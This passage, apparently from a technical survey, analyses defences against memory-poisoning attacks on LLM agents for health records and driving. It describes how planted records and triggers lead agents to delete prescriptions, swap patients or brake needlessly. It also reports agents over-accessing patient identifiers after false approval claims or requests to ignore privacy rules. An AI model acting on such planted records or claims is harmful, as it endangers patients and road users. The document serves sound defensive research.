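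Giving each user a separate memory would stop the basic form of MINJA. But as *MemPoison* points out, an attacker can still reach a private memory through a web page or shared document that the user's agent reads.

Many memory systems already select, rewrite or organise information before storing it, mainly to keep the memory useful. *MemPoison* and *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can still get harmful records into such systems and have them retrieved later. Selecting what to save is therefore not a sufficient safeguard.

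### Rewording the query before retrieval

Another defence rewrites the query, which may break up AgentPoison's trigger, and leaves the stored records alone. When Chen and colleagues tested this in 2024, the attack's outcome success rate fell from 58.3 to 17.0 percent for EHRAgent, but only from 56.8 to 50.0 percent for Agent-Driver.

Part of the gap may come from differences in what the two outcomes measure. Agent-Driver's outcome includes ordinary planning errors, which rewording cannot remove, whereas EHRAgent rarely writes a delete command by accident. The LLM doing the rewording may also be more likely to drop an out-of-place phrase from a clinician's question than to leave something out of a long list of objects and distances.

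Later evidence weakens the case for relying on paraphrasing. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that its attack remained effective against this defense. Its triggers are designed to survive rewriting because the memory systems it targets often rewrite text before saving it.

Rewording the query would not stop some attacks. Any useful rewording has to keep the patient's identifier, which is MINJA's trigger, and changing the query does not remove BALD-RAG's trigger words from the retrieved record. Rewording can also introduce errors, for example by changing a date in a clinical question or a distance in a description of traffic. Even when it works, it only makes a bad record less likely to be retrieved and does not check whether the record is true.

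### Comparing the retrieved records

Some records look harmless until the agent applies them to a particular question. To catch these, *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the model explain separately how it would use each retrieved record to answer the current question. The system then reduces each explanation to a chain of linked ideas and discards records whose chains differ too much from the rest.

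If three records lead from a question about aspirin to searching the prescriptions table and a fourth leads to deleting it, the system rejects the fourth record's reasoning because it differs from the others. It saves that reasoning as a "lesson" in a second memory. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and reconsiders if it finds a close match.

Wei and colleagues tested the defence against AgentPoison on EHRAgent. The first four columns of figures give the outcome success rate.

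| Model and retriever | No defence | LLM reviews each record | Filter for unusual text | A-MemGuard | Accuracy without an attack, before and after adding A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, contrastive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 36.2% | 83.0%, 71.3% |
| LLaMA 3, contrastive | 100% | 72.3% | 97.9% | 36.2% | 62.5%, 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, end-to-end | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | 12.8% | 76.6%, 75.1% |
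| LLaMA 3, end-to-end | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.4% | 48.9%, 39.2% |

Comparing records worked much better than examining each one alone. The abstract's claim that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95 percent fits the retrieval rate, which fell from 100 percent to between 0 and 2.1 percent. But the harmful outcome still followed in more than a third of tests with the contrastive retriever. The defence also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 10 percentage points or more in two of the four combinations, which is a substantial drawback for a clinical tool. Most of the attack rates correspond to a whole number of questions out of 47, so the difference between 12.8 and 6.4 percent may be only three questions.

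The benefit was smaller in other tasks. On general-knowledge questions, A-MemGuard lowered AgentPoison's outcome rate by 5 to 19 percentage points. Against MINJA on multiple-choice questions, it lowered the attack success rate from about 67 to 26 percent with GPT-4o-mini and from 66 to 23 percent with Llama 3.1. Wei and colleagues did not test a driving agent.

A-MemGuard worked better when the agent retrieved more records. With LLaMA 3 and the contrastive retriever, the outcome rate was 42.1 percent with two records and 4.3 percent with eight. AgentPoison pushes its own records to the top, so a longer list adds good records, which A-MemGuard can use to identify the bad ones. In the attack tests by Sunil and colleagues, a longer list helped the attack, probably because the correct records were often closest to the question and the malicious ones ranked lower.

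### Why voting needs enough good records

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes the separation further with a method called RobustRAG. It divides the retrieved passages into groups and has the model answer from each group alone. For a multiple-choice question, it can count the answers as votes. For open-ended text, it either counts keywords across the answers or combines the model's predictions for each next word.

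With one passage in each group, the rule for multiple-choice questions is easy to state. Suppose the agent retrieves k passages and the attacker controls m of them. RobustRAG can guarantee the winning answer if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > m

where the votes come only from the k − m good passages. If ten passages include one bad one and the good passages split seven to two, the lead is five. The attacker can add one vote to the losing side, which is not enough to change the result.

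Most of the tests by Xiang and colleagues allowed only a small number of bad passages, such as one in ten. On questions about recent events, RobustRAG answered 71 percent correctly without an attack, compared with 69 percent for ordinary retrieval. For 38 percent of the questions, it could guarantee a correct answer whatever the attacker wrote in the permitted number of passages. When the method was tested against attacks, their success rate fell from over 90 percent to about 10 percent. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later method for combining retrieved texts, also assumes by default that poisoned texts are a minority. It poisons one of eight retrieved texts (20 percent, rounded down).

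Even if every good record supports the same action, the rule works only when fewer than half of the retrieved records are bad (k − m > m). EHRAgent retrieves four records, so it could tolerate one bad record but not two. Agent-Driver follows a single past trajectory, so it has nothing to vote on. If all the retrieved records are bad, a vote makes the wrong action look well supported. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to isolating and combining records, because AgentPoison aims to have every retrieved record be one it planted. Karamchandani and colleagues describe an attack that adds forged records until they form the majority.

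Retrieving more records could put good records back in the majority, but for Agent-Driver this would take a lot of computation. If all 20 poisoned records came first, the agent would need to retrieve at least 41 records for the good ones to outnumber them. The model would have to produce a separate plan from each record while the car was moving. The 21 good records might also lead to different plans, because the trigger moves the query away from records of scenes that resemble the current one.

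Voting on actions is also difficult because correct actions can differ. Two correct programs may search the same table in different ways, and two safe trajectories may pass an obstacle on opposite sides. Averaging those trajectories could steer the car into the obstacle. RobustRAG's results are for answers and longer texts, so they do not show how well the method would work for code or driving plans.

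### Why a true record of a stop can pass every content check

The poisoned records for Agent-Driver were descriptions of justified stops with a few words added, so a check for correctness or plausibility would accept the action. Such a record doesn't contradict other memories or contain a command, and its origin label could be genuine if the attacker works for the company that supplies the records.

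Comparing records may not help either, because if the agent retrieves several of these cases, they all support stopping. The false association between the added words and stopping is visible only across a group of records.

An operator could check a stored description by regenerating it from the original sensor data. Running Agent-Driver's functions again on the same recording should reproduce the description without the words an attacker added. The operator would have to keep the original recordings and protect the software that describes them, because the check would not help if the attacker had changed that software too.

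An operator could also check whether a group of records arrived in a suspicious pattern. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, argue that coordinated attacks leave signs in metadata, the information stored about each record, and that existing defences examine only the content. Twenty stop records from one account within a minute might deserve review, although an ordinary upload of driving data could look similar. This check would miss a single planted record, which was often enough for an attack to work in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

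When a driving agent retrieves a record of a past stop, it could also check whether the reason for that stop applies to the current scene. Checking the record's content alone cannot establish this.

### Finding and removing a record after a delay

A planted record can cause harm days or months later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that planting the record looks like an ordinary write to memory, and retrieving it looks like an ordinary read. No single session contains evidence of both. If an attacker plants a false patient link on Monday and a clinician asks about that patient on Thursday, an investigator who examines only Thursday's session will see the clinician's innocent question and the bad answer, but not the planting of the link.

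A useful log would therefore list each record's source, every task that retrieved it and any new records those tasks produced. When staff find a bad record, they could first block the agent from retrieving it, then trace and recheck any later records that may have copied its error. In multiple-choice tests by Wei and colleagues, injections into undefended agents succeeded more often over successive rounds, which the researchers attribute to the agent reusing its own corrupted results.

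Restoring an earlier copy of the memory is simpler, but it works only if staff know when the first bad record arrived. It also removes every good record added since then. Keeping suspect records in a separate store, where the agent cannot retrieve them, preserves the evidence and lets staff return any that prove sound.

Repeated checks can also find records that were acceptable at first but later became outdated. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that stores a verifier's assessment with each record, along with how often the agent has used it and which other records it conflicts with. The system uses this information to reduce the influence of risky records and retire outdated ones. It outperformed the strongest earlier memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points. A version with only the verifier also helped, but this one-time filtering did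 not account for most of the gain. The tests measured performance on software, terminal and web tasks, not resistance to attacks.

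## Limiting the actions that a retrieved record can cause

Checks on memory let some bad records through, so an operator also has to limit what the agent can do after retrieving one. The agent may use memory when deciding whether to delete a row or brake hard, but its permission to do so should depend on something that a person with write access to the memory cannot change, such as the user's access rights or the car's current sensor readings.

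### Keeping authority outside the model

Telling the model to follow this principle is not enough, because records, instructions and claims of permission all reach it as text in the same prompt. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tested how a claim of permission affects medical agents. Five models performed clinical tasks on 100 synthetic patients and had access to a tool that returned names, addresses and other identifiers. Some tasks, such as checking for drug interactions, did not require identifiers. Three of the models used the tool in only 0.3 to 1.3 percent of these tasks when given a plain request, but in 43 to 76 percent when the user falsely stated that all tool calls had approval. Claude Opus 4.8 never used it unnecessarily, and GPT-5.5 rarely did unless its instructions told it to gather everything available.

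In that experiment the false claim came from the user, so the figures don't measure how often a stored claim would succeed. But a record stating that a doctor had approved a deletion would enter the prompt in much the same way.

The fixed safety check in Eslami and Yu's vehicle design keeps authority outside the model. It has no memory, so an attacker cannot poison it with a stored record. But their test with a false memory of a fault showed that the check does not evaluate whether there is a reason for an action. The check can also replace a proposed action with a more cautious one, though this would not help with a needless stop, since stopping usually counts as the cautious choice.

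Restricting an agent's permissions also doesn't ensure that the actions it can still take are correct. In *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a more restricted workflow for healthcare agents made attacks less successful overall, but attacks that manipulated diagnoses through data fields worked as well as before.

### Which actions can wait

The right safeguard depends on what happens if the agent acts wrongly and what happens if it doesn't act at all.

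| Action | Can someone reverse it? | Time to decide | Is doing nothing safe? | Independent evidence of the need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping hard | Not after a collision | A fraction of a second | Not if something is in the way | Current sensor data |
| Slowing gently | Usually, by speeding up again | A few seconds | Often, for a short time | Sensors, fault codes, speed limits |
| Deleting a health record | Only if a copy exists | Hours or days | Almost always | An authorised request and the record itself |
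| Reading a health record | No, once someone has seen it | Seconds or minutes | Not if treatment depends on it | The open chart and the user's role |

Deletion is the easiest of these actions to control because a hospital rarely loses anything by keeping a record for another day. The hospital can require several checks before a deletion without interrupting the clinician's work. Reading a record leaves less time for checks, but ordinary software can compare two patient identifiers almost instantly. Hard braking is the most difficult to control because either braking or failing to brake can injure someone, and there is no time to consult a person.

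### Permissions for a health-record agent

The simplest protection against deletion is read-only access, which is all an agent needs if it only answers questions. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a proposed framework for governing agents, uses read-only access in its healthcare example and also limits the agent's access keys to de-identified data. De-identified data suits research but not a clinician who asks about a particular patient.

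Read-only access is one form of least privilege. Under the definition in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025), an agent should also lose any extra right as soon as the action that needed it is complete. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), however, an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them. An administrator can list the rights of an ordinary program in advance because it does a few known things. This is harder for an agent because an LLM can write almost any program.

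A hospital could have the agent answer questions through a read-only account and make corrections through a separate account that can mark an entry as invalid but cannot erase it. Fixed software should choose the account, for example based on which button the clinician pressed, because a poisoned record could influence a model's choice.

Neither account prevents the agent from reading the wrong patient's data. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a gate that limits a record agent to the relevant patient's data before retrieval. It argues that filtering the results afterwards is too late because the agent has already read them. Such a gate could take the patient's identifier from the chart the clinician has open and have the database return only rows with that identifier. If a false memory leads the agent to request patient 1043's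 data while patient 1042's chart is open, the database returns no rows. The software should then report a mismatch, because a clinician could take an empty medication list to mean that the patient takes no drugs.

This check would stop the version of MINJA that swaps patients but not the version that swaps drugs, which leaves the patient unchanged. Legitimate questions that cover many patients, such as which people on a ward take a blood thinner, would need a separate permission. If someone has pasted another patient's details into a note in patient 1042's chart, the database will still return those details.

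### How well automatic access checks work

Hospitals also restrict data by role. Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built GuardAgent, an agent that checks whether another agent has followed such rules. GuardAgent reads the rules, the user's question and the other agent's log, retrieves a similar past case, and writes a short program. Running the program gives the decision by comparing the data used with the data the user may see.

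They tested it on EHRAgent with 316 examples built from 226 questions about eICU data. Each example paired a question with a role (physician, nurse or general administrator), and in 162 of them the role was not allowed to access some of the data. They compared it with putting the rules directly in EHRAgent's prompt and with having an LLM judge each case without writing a program.

| Model | Safeguard | Correct decisions | Forbidden requests caught | Forbidden requests caught with all the restricted data identified |
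|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Rules in EHRAgent's prompt | 81.0% | 90.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 | LLM judge | 97.5% | 100% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4 | GuardAgent | 98.7% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Rules in EHRAgent's prompt | 87.9% | 82.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | LLM judge | 98.4% | 96.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GuardAgent | 99.1% | 98.1% | 96.9% |

Putting the rules in the agent's own prompt was the worst choice. With GPT-4, EHRAgent then answered only 3.2 percent of the permitted questions correctly, although it had answered every question in the test correctly before. GuardAgent didn't wrongly refuse any request with either model, so it left EHRAgent's correct answers unchanged.

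GuardAgent's advantage over a plain LLM judge is less clear. With GPT-4, the judge caught all 162 forbidden requests, while GuardAgent missed about four, but the judge also wrongly refused about eight permitted requests. The paper reports that the judge preserved every permitted answer, which cannot be true given those refusals. GuardAgent was much better at identifying exactly which data the user could not see. In one case, the judge added the diagnosis table to the list of tables a nurse may read, apparently because the question required that table.

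These tests check which tables a role may read, not whether the agent chose the right patient or tried to delete anything, so they do not cover the attacks on EHRAgent. GuardAgent reviews a log that already contains EHRAgent's final answer. This review can keep the answer from reaching the user, but a check meant to prevent deletion would have to run before the delete command. GuardAgent also retrieves past cases from its own memory as examples, so an operator would have to protect that memory too.

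Lee and colleagues' later experiment did place the check before the action. It used 5,188 identifier-tool calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under a strict privacy policy. Of these, 1,356 were unnecessary, and the other 3,832 were for tasks that needed identifiers, such as confirming a date of birth.

| Who or what decides | Unnecessary calls allowed | Necessary calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
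| The same model, asked again | 12 (0.885%) | 48 (1.253%) |
| A second model, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 22 (0.574%) |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0 | 0 |

All 12 mistakes in the first column of results came from requests telling the agent to ignore its privacy rules. The fixed rule was guaranteed a perfect score because it used the same labels that defined which calls were necessary. The two models also received the labelling criterion, so their error rates would probably be higher in a hospital that had not defined its tasks as clearly. A fixed rule is still the better choice when the hospital knows the type of task, because the wording of a record cannot change the rule's decisions.

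Checking the final answer would have missed many of these reads. Under the strictest policy, 48 to 93 percent of the unnecessary calls by the three more permissive models left no identifier in the answer. A reviewer reading those answers would have seen ordinary clinical advice and no sign that the agent had looked up the patient's address.

### When a person has to approve

A hospital can require a member of staff to approve every deletion, but approval is only useful if the reviewer pays attention. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything without reading will be right 99.9 percent of the time and will have little reason to slow down. Eslami and Yu describe how an attacker could make this worse by causing an agent to ask for so many confirmations that the user's replies become rushed and inconsistent, though they did not measure the effect. Physicians in the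 simulation by Biro and colleagues similarly sent faulty drafts without editing them, although they were checking messages, not deletions.

The best remedy is to ask staff for approval less often. An agent with read-only access for routine questions can answer them without approval, so staff can focus on the few requests that would erase or hide information.

A careful reviewer can still approve the wrong action if the information on the screen is false. A poisoned record might lead the agent to describe an active prescription as a duplicate, and the reviewer could then approve deleting it. The approval screen should therefore show the affected rows, read directly from the database, beside the clinician's original request. It can also show the agent's explanation, labeled as the agent's claim.

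Each approval should also cover one exact command and expire after use. If the agent changes the command after an error, it needs a new approval. The system should keep approvals in a store the agent cannot write to, so that a past approval in memory has no effect.

### One delete request, step by step

Suppose a clinician asks the agent to remove a duplicate aspirin entry for patient 1042. The agent retrieves a poisoned record and writes a command that would delete all 14 of the patient's prescriptions.

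The clinician chose to make a correction, so the software uses the account that can only mark entries as invalid. The database rejects the agent's delete command and logs the attempt. The agent then imitates the record in another way, by proposing to mark all 14 entries as errors. The proposal passes the identity check because all the entries belong to patient 1042. A fixed program counts the affected rows and rejects the proposal because the clinician asked to remove only one entry. Without that program, a pharmacist reviewing the proposal would see 14 drugs listed beside the clinician's request about one aspirin entry.

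A more careful attack would change only one entry. If the poisoned record leads the agent to select the patient's active warfarin prescription and call it the duplicate, the user, patient and number of rows are all correct. The system then depends on the pharmacist to notice that the entry is for a different drug. A fixed program could compare the drug names, unless the clinician had written only "remove the duplicate".

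The next protection is to delay removal. Many systems hide an item at once and erase it weeks later, which makes recovery easy but leaves a deleted drug missing from the chart in the meantime. For clinical records, it would be safer to keep the entry visible with a note that someone has asked to remove it, and to hide it only after a second check. Permanent erasure should require a separate account that the agent never uses. Earlier versions and backups can then restore the entry if somebody notices the mistake, but by then the patient may have missed a dose of a drug such as warfarin.

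### Why a person cannot approve a stop

Human approval can't work for emergency braking. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers

30 m/s × 5 s = 150 m

while a person takes five seconds to understand a request and answer it. The same car could have stopped in about 56 metres by braking at 8 m/s². Even a one-second decision would use up 30 metres. A remote operator can help after the car has stopped, for example by confirming that it may move off, but an automatic system has to decide whether to brake.

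That system could be an independent monitor that compares each request for hard braking with current sensor data. For a stationary obstacle at distance d, the constant deceleration needed to stop just before it is

required deceleration = v² / 2d

A car travelling at 30 m/s must brake at 7.5 m/s² to stop before a stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead, so a request to brake at 8 m/s² is reasonable. If the nearest obstacle is 200 metres ahead, the car needs to brake at only 2.25 m/s², and nothing visible justifies the same request. For a moving obstacle, the monitor would also need the obstacle's speed and direction.

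The monitor should also measure the gap to the vehicle behind and how fast it is closing. A vehicle close behind is a reason to brake more gently when the road ahead is clear, but the car may have to brake hard for a pedestrian whatever is behind it. The monitor will usually detect only the nearest following vehicle, though vehicles further back can also be in danger. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) explains that drivers' reaction delays add up along a line of traffic, so a later vehicle may not stop in time even if the first follower does.

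The agent's explanation is poor evidence for the monitor. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 explanations and planned paths from Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's open driving model. They judged 50 of the explanations unreliable, mostly because they described something the cameras did not support. One described a car in the next lane as directly ahead. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a path that did not match. The best automatic check for such mismatches often raised false alarms. It scored between 0.65 and 0.82 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The monitor should therefore disregard a statement that the car is stopping for a pedestrian until a separate sensor channel has detected the pedestrian.

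### What driving monitors have achieved so far

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with some of the independence this would require. The monitor has its own laser scanner and computer and receives only the planned path from the main driving system. It looks for objects in the area the car's body will sweep through, then calculates how urgently the car must brake. The paper reports tests of the braking decision in simulation at 3 to 30 km/h.

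When a vehicle ahead braked, the monitor missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. It missed 24.2 percent of avoidable collisions (8,387 of 34,663) when a small target, such as a pedestrian, crossed the car's path. It also braked in 1.12 percent of the crossings that would not have led to a collision (799 of 71,497).

Pan and colleagues designed this monitor to add braking when the main system misses a hazard. If it misses a pedestrian, the car is no worse off than it would be without the monitor. Those error rates would have different consequences if the monitor could also block braking, because the same miss could then cancel a correct emergency stop that the main system had requested. The monitor also senses only what is in front of the car, and the simulation did not include following traffic.

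A monitor that reads the driving model's internal data has a similar problem with errors. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced RiskMonitor, which predicts whether a planned path will lead to a collision. On recorded nuScenes scenes, its better version caught 34 to 54 percent of dangerous episodes, depending on the driving model, with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71 to 84 percent with one every 30 seconds. No passenger would tolerate that many emergency stops. The test contained only about 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure how the monitor performs at a more acceptable rate, such as one false alarm an hour.

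In simulated dangerous scenarios, braking when RiskMonitor raised an alarm reduced the collision rate from 63.9 to 23.7 percent. The scenarios involved stationary, oncoming and crossing road users, so they did not test whether someone behind would hit the braking car.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) reports that a rule-based check that rejected bad plans without offering better ones reduced collisions on difficult simulated routes from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but also lowered the share of routes completed successfully from 63.4 to 60.0 percent. In a separate comparison, a monitor that braked whenever the car broke a safe-distance rule lowered success from 63.8 to 55.6 percent. Better scene detection and a planner that could reverse or steer round obstacles raised success to 83.4 percent, with 0.145 collisions per route. That planner uses a large model and takes seconds to respond, so it can help a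 blocked car get moving but is too slow to judge whether the car needs to make an emergency stop.

### Needless stops against suppressed stops

A monitor with a veto has to balance two kinds of harm. Let p be the chance that a request for hard braking responds to a real emergency, M the harm from blocking a necessary stop, and N the harm from allowing a needless one. Blocking the request causes less expected harm only if

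p × M < (1 − p) × N, or p < N / (N + M)

If blocking a necessary stop is 50 times as harmful as allowing a needless one, the monitor should intervene only when p is below 1/51, or about 2 percent. If a lorry close behind makes a needless stop five times as harmful, the threshold rises to 5/55, or about 9 percent. These weights are invented, but with any similar weights the monitor has to be almost certain that the road is clear before it intervenes. Pan and colleagues' results for crossing pedestrians fall well short of that certainty.

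The monitor could instead allow partial braking, up to 3 m/s², for 0.2 seconds while it collects two more scans, then allow full braking unless they clearly show an empty road. In a real emergency at 30 m/s, this would lengthen the stopping distance from about 56 to 60 metres. Limiting braking for 0.5 seconds would lengthen it to about 65 metres. The extra distance could be fatal, so the monitor should allow full braking immediately whenever its first scan shows something in the way.

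### One braking request, step by step

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on an open road with another car 25 metres behind. The agent retrieves several poisoned records of justified stops and requests braking at 8 m/s².

The monitor detects nothing in the car's path for 100 metres, so it limits braking to 3 m/s². Two scans later the road is still clear, so the monitor keeps the limit. The car has slowed by only 0.6 m/s (about 2 km/h), and the driver behind has time to respond to the gentle braking.

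If the scanner had found a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the required deceleration would have been 6.7 m/s², and the monitor would have allowed the full request at once. A red light or a stopped school bus is harder for the monitor to handle, because there may be no object in the lane. The limit of 3 m/s² still lets the car stop in about 67 metres, which is enough if the agent detects the light or bus in time. If the agent detected it late, the car would need to brake harder than the limit allows, so the monitor would need its own way of recognising signals and school buses.

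Several failures remain:

- **A hidden pedestrian.** The agent may brake because it has seen a child run behind a parked van. The scanner sees an empty lane, so the monitor could weaken a correct stop.
- **Shared false data.** A planted tool, as in FuncPoison, could mislead the monitor as well if it used the same function library as the agent.
- **A gentle but needless stop.** If the poisoned records keep influencing the agent, the car will come to rest in a live traffic lane after about seven seconds.
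- **A different target action.** A monitor for hard braking does nothing about a wrong lane change or acceleration towards an obstacle.

When the agent calls for a gentle stop, a better fallback than forcing the car to keep moving is to have it leave the traffic lane before stopping and alert a remote operator. Forcing it to keep moving would be dangerous because the agent might be right to stop.

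### Rules for vehicles

UN Regulation 155 is binding where authorities use it to approve vehicles, including in the European Union and Japan. It requires a manufacturer to run an approved cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, including risks from suppliers, and monitor for attacks after sale. Its list of threats includes attacks on outside servers and manipulation of vehicle data, which could cover a poisoned memory. The regulation does not prescribe a test for agent memory or an independent check on braking.

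Eslami and Yu argue that this framework and ISO/SAE 21434, an industry standard for vehicle cybersecurity, assume components with predictable behaviour and provide no way to analyse failures in an agent's reasoning or long-term memory. This criticism of the methods is fair, but a manufacturer still has to assess the risks of whatever is in the vehicle.

Braking rules address needless stops more directly. UN Regulation 152, on emergency braking in cars and vans, requires systems to be designed to avoid automatic braking when there is no risk of an imminent collision. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre and links such manoeuvres to an imminent collision risk. Each regulation covers a particular system, so whether it applies to a driving agent depends on what the manufacturer submits for approval.

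The United States does not apply these UN regulations. Its emergency-braking standard, FMVSS 127, as issued in 2024, includes tests for false activation and sets a compliance date of September 2029 for most new cars. NHTSA can order a recall for any safety defect, including one caused by memory, but its cybersecurity advice to manufacturers is not binding. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough, which would include a needless stop caused by a correct but unsuitable record. Both ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

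### Rules for health-record agents

The HIPAA Security Rule applies to most US healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. Besides the logging and backups described earlier, it requires them to restrict access to authorised people and programs, verify who is seeking access, and protect electronic health information from improper alteration or destruction. An agent's memory often contains patients' identifiers and clinical details, so the rule can cover the memory as well as the main database. The rule does not specifically require human approval or delayed deletion.

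HIPAA's privacy rule limits many uses of patient data to the minimum necessary. Lee and colleagues point out that this standard exempts treatment, and that organisations apply it through staff roles rather than by reviewing each request. A check on every tool call would therefore go further than the law requires.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software only if it counts as a medical device, which depends mainly on what the maker intends it to do. A program that only stores and displays records is generally not a device, but one that recommends a dose may be. Adding a memory to a program doesn't settle whether it is a device. For devices that can connect to the internet, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the maker to plan for vulnerabilities, maintain processes that keep the device reasonably secure, and list its software components. The FDA's cybersecurity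 guidance adds nonbinding recommendations on access control, logging and recovery.

### The EU AI Act and voluntary guidance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and requires protection where appropriate against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article does not mention poisoned memory, though a planted record could count as such an input. It requires makers to deal with feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale, but leaves open whether saving new cases counts as learning if an agent's model stays the same.

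These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a health-record agent falls in the second group if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. An agent that only retrieves records may fall outside both groups. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, but the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

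OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, includes memory poisoning and overwhelming the human reviewer in its list of agentic AI risks. The list has no legal force, but a hospital could make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. Eslami and Yu note that the list was not written for vehicles and does not cover their real-time limits, so a carmaker that followed it could still have no safeguard against a needless stop.
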